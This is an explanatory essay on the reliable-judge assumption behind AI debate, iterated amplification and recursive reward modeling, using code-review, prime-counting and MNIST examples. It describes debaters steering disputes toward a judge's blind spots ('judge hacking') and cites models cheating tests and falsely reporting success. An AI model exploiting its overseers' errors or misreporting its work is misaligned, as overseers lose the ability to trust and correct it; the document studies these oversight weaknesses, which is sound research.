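# The reliable-judge assumption in safety arguments for AI debate and amplification

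## What the assumption says and why the arguments need it

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to train and supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Its best-known proposals, debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, all date from 2018. Each comes with an argument that training will reward true answers. These arguments rely on a judge, either a person or a model standing in for one, whose verdicts on small questions decide the reward. The reliable-judge assumption is that these verdicts are right, or right often enough.

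Developers ordinarily train models on human feedback. Someone rates a model's work, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works only as long as the ratings track quality. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. If such a judge approves broken code, training reinforces whatever made the code look sound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining ones cluster where reviewers are least likely to look. It cites behaviour already seen in models from the first half of 2026. On coding tasks that had no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely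 reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors of this sort fairly easily, but the worry is about tasks where they cannot.

### Three schemes and one code review

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems compete, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain in reward is the other's loss. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) stresses that the judge only has to choose between competing solutions, not solve the problem.

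Iterated amplification comes from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the replies into one answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better model.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out recursive reward modeling. A reward model learns from a user's feedback which outcomes the user wants, and an agent then trains on the model's rewards. That agent helps the user evaluate the work of the next agent, whose task is broader and harder.

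*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the common idea with an example from programming. A developer wants to train a model to write large pull requests, which are bundles of changes to a program that a colleague must approve. Having an expert read every one during training would take far too long, so one debater writes the pull request and a second debater reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), claiming that the library does not behave as the author describes. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production servers run a different version from the documented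 one. A human judge can now look up the version and see who is right without understanding the pull request.

"Which version runs in production?" is a leaf question, a small question at the end of a debate or decomposition that the judge answers directly. Amplification and recursive reward modeling could also reach this question. In amplification, the person would split "is this pull request correct?" into questions about single functions, and copies of the model would answer those. After enough rounds of training, some of the answers would depend on earlier answers about library versions. The scheme relies on the person's judgment at every split and every recombination, as well as on the leaf questions. In recursive reward modeling, the user would first train an assistant to check library versions and run tests, then use its report to grade the pull request.

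If the judge consults the wrong server in that one lookup, the wrong debater gets the reward for thousands of lines of code.

### The assumption in its general form

In general form, the assumption is that the judge's verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that actually reach the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses similar wording. The code review example shows where the argument for debate uses this assumption. Done in full, the review would cover every function, input and library call, with the judge answering at the end of each branch. This full computation, usually written M, is too large to run in practice. Debate is meant to reproduce M's output while following a single branch, because a debater who lies about any branch gives the opponent a reason to pick that one.

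The safety argument therefore has two parts, which Irving separates explicitly. The first is that the full computation is safe, including versions of it with small disturbances. The second is that training by debate yields one of those versions. Systematic human bias can make the first part false, whether or not the second holds.

Most of the mathematics concerns the second part and represents the judge as a human oracle, written H or O. The oracle is a black box that takes any question and returns an answer in one step. Given "production runs version 3", for example, it returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The model leaves out the time a person would need to answer and the reasons they would have. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still uses this idealisation.

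The theorems also concern equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the reviewer always exposes false claims about library versions, the author gains nothing by making one, and honest play can be stable. But the judge's verdicts determine what counts as a gain. If the judge always believes the documentation over the server, the author does best by citing the documentation even when it is out of date, and no reply helps the reviewer. Better training does not help, because it brings the debaters closer to the strategy this judge rewards.

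So the arguments need the assumption, but "reliably enough" doesn't specify the accuracy required, the distribution of questions or the standard of truth. Whether a judge meets the condition may depend on any of these.

### How accurate

A random error varies between repetitions of the same question. Suppose a tired reviewer misreads the version number one time in five. If eleven such reviewers look independently and the majority decides, the chance of a correct verdict rises from 80% to almost 99%. Theoretical models can include this kind of error without much trouble. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows the oracle to be stochastic, with each reply an independent random draw.

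A systematic error is one that the judge makes every time a given question comes up. The reviewer who thinks that documentation always matches the installed version will give the same wrong answer all eleven times. Voting can even make errors more likely. If judges answer a question correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven gets it right only about 25% of the time. UK AISI lists limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues study another in *Confirmation Bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a reviewer who expects a trusted author's code to work may skim past the line that breaks it.

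How many systematic errors an argument can stand is a further matter. Worst-case correctness means that the judge is right on every question that anyone could put, so that no library, however obscure, causes a slip. Average-case correctness is more modest, and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, gives it a precise form. The judge H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions x drawn from a distribution μ:

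Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

With ε = 0.01, the judge may get one library check in a hundred wrong. The condition does not restrict which checks those are, so the errors could be scattered or could all concern the same badly documented package.

A single number for a judge's reliability can also combine two kinds of error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) requires separate rates for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Looking up the version in stale documentation can pass a false claim even when the person reads the documentation correctly. Looking at the server is a good check, but the person may misread the number. More careful judges would misread the number less often, but they would not reduce the errors caused by stale documentation.

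Human time is scarce, so training would usually rely on a simulated judge, a model that predicts what the human judge would say, for most verdicts. Irving and colleagues observe that developers can measure how well the two match by showing both the same debate. But this measures only agreement with the human, so it would not detect a human blind spot that the simulated judge had faithfully copied.

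### On which questions

A judge's error rate depends on the distribution μ of questions used to measure it, and there are at least two candidates for μ. The natural distribution is the mix of questions that people ordinarily face, such as the library checks that come up in a working week. The induced distribution is the mix of leaf questions that reaches the judge once the AI systems have learned to play well. Irving points out that the two can be very different, and that accuracy on the natural distribution does not establish safety.

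In the code review example, suppose judges answer 99% of ordinary version questions correctly, and all their errors involve packages whose version a hidden setting overrides. A debater defending a false claim is more likely to win if it steers the dispute towards such a package, so training rewards steering. Before long, most leaf questions could be about these packages. The judges would then be wrong in most debates, even though they would still answer 99% of ordinary version questions correctly.

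If no question is more than k times as likely in debates as in ordinary life, the judge's error rate in debates is at most k times ε. For ε = 0.01 and k = 10, the bound is 10%, which may be tolerable. At k = 100 it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Nothing built into competitive training keeps k small, and a debater who benefits from the judge's mistakes has a reason to raise it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call AI systems' exploitation of judges' biases "judge hacking" and list preventing it among the open problems of debate training.

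The obvious remedy is to test judges on the induced distribution. As Irving notes, developers can at least observe this distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, whereas the natural distribution may be unknown. But these records don't show whether the judge's answers are right, so that remains an assumption. The test also has to wait until debaters have been trained against a particular judge, because the induced distribution doesn't exist before then. If the judge then learns to handle hidden settings, further training can reward the debaters for finding some other weakness.

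Amplification and recursive reward modeling have no debaters, but they face versions of the same problem. Christiano and colleagues need a training distribution broad enough to cover both the questions of interest and every subquestion that arises in answering them. They also need to constantly update their simulated human, because the answers it combines change as the model improves. For reward modeling, Leike and colleagues want accurate rewards even in situations the agent has never visited, but machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs similar to their training data.

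### Against which standard of truth

Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on what it is compared with. In the library version, it can be compared with a plain fact. UK AISI uses this type of standard when it supposes that outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can tell immediately what it is. The standard is less obvious for questions of value. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), roughly equate human values with whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". On that view, a hasty verdict is wrong if the same person would withdraw it after thinking longer.

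Many of the theorems define the truth through the judge's own answers instead of using either standard. In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use drafting a legal contract as the motivating example, where "correctness is defined by human judgement". Formally, the correct answer to a question x is yes exactly when M, consulting the oracle O wherever its instructions require, outputs yes. In the paper with the code-review example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define correctness similarly for their protocol, prover-estimator debate. The correct answer to a leaf question is the oracle's reply, and the correct answer to each larger question is computed from the correct answers below it.

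There are good reasons to define truth by human judgment. Whether a contract clause is "reasonable" may have no answer beyond what competent people would decide. Christiano and colleagues say that amplification has no external measure of a good answer, and that the standard is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers. A proof about such a process needs some definition of truth, and human judgment provides one.

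But in the code review, this definition can make broken code count as correct. The production servers run version 2 of the library, but the judge trusts the documentation and answers that they run version 3. Under the definition, "production runs version 3" is now a correct answer, and a pull request that works only with version 3 is correct too, if nothing else is wrong with it. The debater who is honest in the theorem's sense defends the pull request and wins. The code then crashes, even though every step of the proof is valid.

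The reliable-judge assumption is no longer a premise of the theorem, since the oracle cannot be wrong about a truth that consists of its own answers. The argument needs it again when someone reads the conclusion, "debate yields the correct answer", as a statement about software or safety. Checking the proof more carefully will not reveal the assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised one of their main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, but this settles only whether the theorem follows from its definitions. Whether a real judge's answers, combined as M prescribes, amount to the truth that users care about depends on people and on M, which may be designed to ask in several ways and so avoid some of the judge's errors.

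The alternative is to treat verdicts and truth as separate and measure the effect when they differ. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, after starting from the usual definition. In their model, each possible judge determines exactly one set of true answers, and the debaters do not know which judge they face, so they have to learn from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues then allow up to k verdicts to differ from those of the true judge. They prove that on some problems the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes when all the verdicts are correct, but every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d times k when k verdicts are corrupt. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, good algorithms keep the total number of mistakes close to k over long runs, so the learner's error rate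 approaches that of the feedback. In debate, the learner's error rate may stay many times higher than the judge's, even over long runs and with a judge who is rarely wrong.

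## The original debate proposal: a judge who is right by definition

### The game

Irving and colleagues define debate as a game between two AI agents, Alice and Bob:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
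5. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

Only training requires full debates. Afterwards the developer can stop at step 2 and use the answer.

The paper's example question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It shouldn't end just because the judge feels certain, since a judge who felt certain after hearing "Bali" had not thought of passports. An agent also can't change its answer halfway. If Alice responds to Bali with "no, Hawaii", she loses, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska.

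These four statements leave out a lot about the vacations, such as the price of flights or the weather in February. The debate follows only one branch of the argument, but if both agents choose well at every turn, its result is evidence about the branches they didn't explore. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move was good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

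Debate favours the truth only if the paper's central claim holds, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. If the claim holds, they hope that both agents will try to tell the truth at equilibrium, that self-play training will get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting agents will be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures. The claim is as much about the judge as the agents, because Bob refutes a lie only if the judge accepts his refutation.

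### From P to PSPACE

To find out how far debate could go with ideal players, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that returns 1 for true and 0 for false. H represents a judge with limited time, so it has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The agents can compute anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later replaced this assumption because it let the honest agent simulate exponentially many steps.

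Without any agents, H has to answer the question q alone and can solve the problems in the class P, which are those that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Now suppose Alice can give H something to check. Working out whether 500 exams fit into ten time slots without a clash for any student may be very hard, but if Alice presents a timetable x, H can quickly check it for clashes. The class NP consists of problems of this kind, where every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check.

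Next, Bob replies with y. Alice now needs a statement that holds up against every objection. For example, she might have to name a destination that Bob cannot beat. With more turns, the choices keep alternating. The symbol ∃ ("there is") marks Alice's choices, and ∀ ("for every") marks Bob's.

| Debate | The answer to q is yes when | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Alice makes one statement | ∃x. H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
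| Alice makes a statement, Bob replies | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, provided the description of its state stays small. No one has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but the best known algorithms for many of its problems take exponential time.

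By the theorem, every problem L in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns solves L. The proof uses a standard result in complexity theory, that every such L has a function H and a number of turns for which the alternating formula is true exactly when the right answer is yes. The debate turns this formula into a game. If the formula is true, Alice has a winning choice at each of her turns whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob has one at each of his whatever Alice does.

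H appears only once in the formula, after all the choices. The agents use those choices to compete over which input H will receive, so their skill can affect the result only through H's reply to it.

The theorem begins with a problem and picks an H to suit it. To apply it to people, one would have to begin with an existing judge and show that debate before this judge leads to the truth, which is a different claim. For any given H, good or bad, optimal play solves some problem, namely the one that H defines through the formula. In a finite game with no hidden information and no draws, one player always has a winning strategy, so a debate before a faulty judge gives just as definite an answer as a debate before a perfect one. Irving and colleagues acknowledge, in their list of future work, that the judges in their model are "limited but free of error".

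Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies. They don't expect real machine learning to solve all of PSPACE, and claim only that the quality of supervision need not be what limits it. Lechner and colleagues doubt that computing power is the right thing to model. They expect an AI's advantage over people to come mostly from facts it has learned, and they point out that a winning strategy can exist even if no training process finds it.

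### Counting primes with one mistaken judgment

Testing whether one number is prime is quick, but counting the primes below 2ⁿ this way means testing 2ⁿ numbers, and even the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Debate can check a claimed count in n rounds. Alice states the number of primes below 2ⁿ and the number below the halfway point, and subtraction gives her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this on the half Bob chose, and after n rounds only one number is left. Alice's count for it, 1 or 0, commits her to its being prime or not, and H tests the number to decide who wins.

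For n = 64, this settles a question about 18 quintillion numbers with simple arithmetic and one primality test. As long as H is right about every number, a truthful Alice wins whichever halves Bob picks. If her total is false, Bob can always pick halves that lead to a false claim that H will reject.

Suppose H's only mistake is to take one composite number p for a prime. The consequences below follow from the rules of the protocol but are not results in the 2018 paper.

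There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose H is right about every number from 0 to 15 except 9, which it takes for a prime. Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 to 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 to 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

At every split, Alice assigns the extra prime to the half that contains 9 and gives the true count for the other half. If Bob disputes the other half, Alice keeps giving true counts there and wins. If he follows the false counts instead, he reaches 9, where H returns 1 and Alice wins again. Bob knows that 9 is 3 times 3, but H's answer decides the debate.

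Alice would have lost by telling the truth. If she claims six primes, Bob can dispute her correct count for 8 to 15, then for 8 to 11, then for 8 to 9, and finally for 9 itself. She is then committed to claiming that 9 is not prime, and H rules against her.

The same reasoning works for any n and any pattern of mistakes, provided the judge gets the arithmetic right. π_H denotes the number of integers in a range that H accepts as prime. If Alice's count for a range equals π_H, she can split it so that both halves also match π_H. If her count differs from π_H, the count for at least one half must differ too, and Bob can point to that half. H decides at the last step. With optimal play, Alice therefore wins exactly when her total is π_H for the whole range, even if H is wrong about which numbers are prime. In this example, that total is the true count plus one.

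This judge's average-case correctness is nearly perfect. For n = 64, it is wrong on only one of about 18 quintillion numbers, and no feasible test on randomly drawn numbers would find the mistake. But whenever Alice gives the true total, a Bob who plays optimally brings the dispute to p. Training that rewards Alice for winning would therefore push her towards the false total.

A prime count that is off by one is close enough for this question, but larger error rates add up. Only about one in 43 of the numbers below 2⁶⁴ is prime, so a judge who mistook 1% of the composites for primes would make the winning total about 42% too high. If the question is whether the number of primes is even, a single mistake makes the answer wrong. Mistakes can also cancel out. If H rejected one real prime as well as accepting p, the total would be correct again, although some of the counts behind it would be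 wrong.

Other debates leave more room for error. If Alice makes a claim and Bob replies once, a false claim wins only if H wrongly dismisses every objection that refutes it. If Bob has ten separate good objections, H would have to wrongly dismiss all ten for Alice to win. A true claim is easier to defeat, because Bob needs only one bad objection that H wrongly accepts. The number of mistakes it takes for the wrong side to win therefore depends on the question as well as on the judge.

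### A threshold for human judges

Irving and colleagues did not assume that people are like H. They worried mainly about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. For example, many people accept the argument "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because they know the conclusion is true. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because things that aren't flowers, such as cats, also need water.

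Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob may have a sound refutation, but it could rest on a premise that both agents accept and the judge does not. Because the debate follows only one path, Bob may never get to defend that premise. In a post accompanying the paper, Irving and colleagues conceded that "humans might simply be poor judges", either because of such biases or because even the simplest disputed facts are too hard for them.

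They are hopeful because they take the PSPACE argument to indicate that, above some threshold of judge performance, only the agents' capacity limits debate in practice. They leave open whether people are above that threshold. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone points out the bias could end up with unbiased debates, while a judge who is happy to hear the bias confirmed could end up with debates even more biased than the judge. They say that the threshold is "only intuition". The range between the two outcomes could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fail on many of them.

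The theorem's support for a threshold depends on what "performance" means, and it is good if the word means how much the judge can take in and work out. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, this limit loses nothing, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and then looking at the final score. *Debate is efficient with your time* gives a much stronger result. One agent writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation made up of a million elementary logic operations, the judge has to read about 23 bits, 20 to find the step and three to check it. Judges who read only a logarithmic number of bits can still decide everything in PSPACE, so the threshold for this kind of ability is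 very low.

If "performance" means how often the judge is right, the theorem supports no threshold below perfect accuracy, since the judge in the prime-counting game fails with one mistake in 18 quintillion. A threshold may exist for the questions people care about, many of which allow more than one refutation, but evidence for it would have to come from studying people and those questions.

The two kinds of performance can also conflict. Irving and colleagues suspect that people who see only a small window of a debate will make more mistakes, because it is an unnatural way to judge. They describe a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The agents narrow the dispute to a single inference, and the judge has to decide whether the conclusion follows from three premises full of unfamiliar terms. A person with basic mathematical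 training might be able to do this from the form of the inference alone. But an agent might slip in a statement that only looks logical, and Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about the procedure.

### Improving the judges

The 2018 paper suggests several remedies for judges who fall below the threshold. One is a majority vote among randomly chosen judges, which reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Some evidence for this remedy comes from an experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which debate combined with weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

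Developers could also give more weight to better judges, if they can identify them. Irving and colleagues propose comparing a judge's verdicts with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote, or testing judges separately. They cite Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who in 1997 partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Separate tests look more promising for systematic errors, because when the majority is wrong, comparing judges with the majority penalizes those who noticed the mistake.

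Another option is to train the judges. Irving and Askell compare this to Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals for years. Even brief training in probability improved people's forecasts one to two years later. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but debate is meant for questions where nobody has an answer to check against. Judges would therefore have to practise on questions with known answers and apply the skill to the rest. Irving and Askell say that experiments still have to show that the skill transfers.

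Instructions may also help. Irving and colleagues mention Dan Kahan's finding that people score higher on science tests when asked what they know instead of what they believe. Two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, and one found that it does not.

Finally, it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge with confidence, and not use debate for them. This is practical when errors follow a visible pattern, for instance if judges regularly go wrong on problems about probability. It would not have helped with the prime count, because the list of questions to avoid would have to include p. A list of topics would also miss a weakness for a certain style of argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured one such weakness, finding that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points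 towards whichever side used it, right or wrong.

All these remedies also have to work against agents that are trying to win. Irving and colleagues expect optimal play to include attempts to influence the judge's biases. They think these attempts would help if biases are easier to reduce than to strengthen, and do harm otherwise.

"AI Safety via Debate" proposes asking for the judge's opinion after each statement as a partial check on whether a debate is working. If the opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate has not settled the question. A steady opinion is weaker evidence that the debate worked, because a judge with a firm false belief may be steady from the start.

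### When an agent admits ignorance

Some questions will be too hard for the agents or take too long to debate. Irving and colleagues want agents to admit ignorance in these cases rather than guess, so they would instruct the judge to reward an agent that says the question cannot be settled and successfully defends that claim. Without the requirement to defend it, an agent could win any debate by pleading ignorance.

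They illustrate this with a debate that lasts at most 100 moves, about a game that may last longer. Alice claims that the game will last too long for the debate to resolve it. The two agents then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could resolve the question. If he does not, Alice's claim was justified.

The right balance is hard to verify. Developers would notice if agents pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice when Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob cannot win by pointing this out. Irving and colleagues write that "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous".

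This rule protects against questions that are too hard for the agents or too long for the debate, but it does much less about a judge who is confidently wrong. In the prime-counting game, both agents know all the relevant facts, and Alice has no reason to plead ignorance when she can win by claiming seven primes. Bob could warn that H is unreliable about 9, but the warning would help only if the judge could act on it.

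### An early experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018, language models were too weak to hold a useful debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters had an advantage over the judge, a small neural network, because only they could see the whole image.

Irving and colleagues first trained the judge to recognise digits from a few non-black pixels chosen at random. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six pixels and 48.2% of the time when given four. They then kept the judge fixed. In each debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both had to declare their digit in advance. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel each, and the player whose digit the judge scored higher at the end won. Players could choose their pixels freely but could not alter them, so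 all the evidence was genuine.

The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge while searching. They therefore came close to optimal play against a known judge. For each image, Irving and colleagues ran the debate with each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any succeeded. The honest player still won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

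The judge thus did far better with pixels chosen by two opponents than with random ones, even though one opponent was trying to mislead it. Irving and colleagues explain that an image probably contains more pixels that make a convincing case for the true digit than for a false one. The result illustrates the proposal's central claim on a small scale, and it also shows that a judge's error rate on ordinary inputs can overstate its error rate in debate, where an honest player selects half of the evidence.

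The honest player's advantage depended heavily on the rules. In a variant where the liar did not have to declare a digit in advance, it could adapt its case to the pixels already revealed, and it won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

In the six-pixel debates with declared digits, successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, probably partly because players could reveal only non-black pixels. An 8 has strokes where a 5 has empty background, so the honest player could have exposed the lie by showing a black pixel there if the rules had allowed it.

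## Iterated amplification: small errors repeated over many steps

In debate, a single mistaken judgment can decide the outcome because one debater has a reason to steer towards it. Basic iterated amplification has no competing players who gain from the person's mistakes. But the person takes part in every split and recombination, so ordinary slips have many chances to enter an answer, and the model then trains on that answer.

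### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. To answer a question, H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and H reads the reply before asking the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes the final answer. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H and X answer a sample of questions together, and the developer records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers. H′ is this scheme's simulated judge.
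3. H′ and X answer many more questions together.
4. X learns to give those answers directly.

X starts out answering at random, so its replies are useless to H. But H can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X also learns to answer. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. For example, with three subquestions per question and ten levels, the bottom level would have 59,049 copies.

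Christiano and colleagues describe how H might compare two designs for a city's transit system by asking about their usefulness, costs and risks. For the result to be right, H has to ask about everything that matters. If H never asks about disruption during construction, nothing prompts X to mention it. H also has to combine the replies correctly, and this requires value judgments, such as how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones.

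The paper's key assumption is weaker than this. It is only that H and several copies of X do better together than one copy alone, and even a 10% improvement would give a useful training signal. This is enough for X to make progress, but answers can improve on average in every round while H's blind spot about construction remains unchanged.

H's task also changes as X improves. Early on, H has to spot incoherent replies, and later H has to combine plausible forecasts whose flaws are much harder to see. A test of H's reliability in the first rounds is therefore weak evidence of H's reliability in the last ones. The finished X doesn't have to follow H's decomposition, so its answers may not show the step where an error came in.

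### Experiments with an expert that makes no mistakes

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks. In one, X is given a rule that sends each of 64 items to a different item, and has to compute where a given item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The other tasks include finding the shortest path through a network and adding up the values of a function over all inputs that match a pattern.

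A hand-coded algorithm took the place of H. To find where an item would be after 40 applications of the rule, it asked where the item would be after 20, and then where that result would be after 20 more. It always split questions correctly, and when it asked a basic question, such as where the rule sends one item, it immediately received the correct answer.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Training took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm, depending on the task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. This supports the claim that learning to split a problem can take far less training data than learning to solve it.

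Errors could still come from X, which was an imperfect imitation, and accuracy fell slightly with each level of recursion. In the task with the 64 items, a wrong halfway point leads to a wrong end point unless the second half also contains an error, because the rule never sends two items to the same place. The error rate at one level is therefore at most twice the rate at the level below, plus whatever imitation adds. If imitation adds 0.1% each time, the bound grows from 0.1% to 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5% and 3.1% over five levels. More training can reduce these errors, but it would not reduce errors in H's decomposition, because X learns to reproduce those.

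The shortest-path algorithm included error correction. It compared X's suggested first step with an alternative, checked that both were real neighbours of the starting point, and kept the one closer to the destination. When the replies were inconsistent, it returned a question mark instead of an answer.

Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy decompositions. The experiments also don't test the reliable-judge assumption, because the expert they used was reliable by construction.

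### One hundred steps

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the basic rule for independent errors. If each of N steps fails with probability ε, and any failure makes the final answer wrong, the answer is right with probability (1 − ε)^N. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that probability is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

If three people or models carry out each step independently and the majority answer is used, a step fails only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. This gives about a 97% chance that all 100 steps succeed, but takes three times the work.

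Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that this method can work on a very large scale. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made no mistakes. It called a small language model separately for each move and sampled answers until one move led every other by three votes.

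By their formula, a model with a 1% error rate would complete a million steps about 36% of the time if the winning answer at each step needed a three-vote lead, and about 99% of the time if it needed a four-vote lead. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Every prompt in the experiment also contained the correct strategy, which removed the risk of a bad decomposition, as the handwritten algorithm did in the amplification experiments. Voting therefore only had to correct mistakes in carrying out the plan.

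The 37% figure also depends on the errors being independent. Without that condition, *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves only that the success rate lies between one minus the sum of the error rates and the reliability of the weakest step. For 100 steps with 1% errors, that range is 0% to 99%. According to *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), success is more frequent than the product of the steps' reliabilities when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and less frequent when errors are spread out or when handoffs between steps introduce new ones.

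One mistake can also make the next more likely. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) found that the test error of small fine-tuned language models can grow faster than linearly with the number of steps. Recursion offers some protection because a model can discard the intermediate work on a subtask once it has the result, as *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out. Mistakes in that work can then affect neighbouring subtasks only through a wrong result. The effect of a wrong result depends on how sensitive the larger answer is to it, and the stability condition in prover-estimator debate limits this sensitivity.

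Adding levels can sometimes make oversight safer because it narrows each gap in ability, but it also creates more points of failure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models this trade-off in chains where each system, once overseen, helps to oversee a stronger one. In its numerical examples, oversight still succeeded less than 52% of the time for systems 400 Elo points above the first overseer. In chess, a 400-point gap means the stronger player scores about ten times as many points as the weaker one.

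### When the voters share a misconception

The table assumes each voter is wrong 1% of the time at each step. Majority voting doesn't remove systematic errors, so if all three voters share every mistake, the 100-step success rate stays at 37%. Even a small proportion of shared errors limits how much voting can improve that rate.

| Errors shared by all voters | One voter | Majority of three | Very many voters |
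|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 97% | almost 100% |
| One in ten | 37% | 88% | 90% |
| All | 37% | 37% | 37% |

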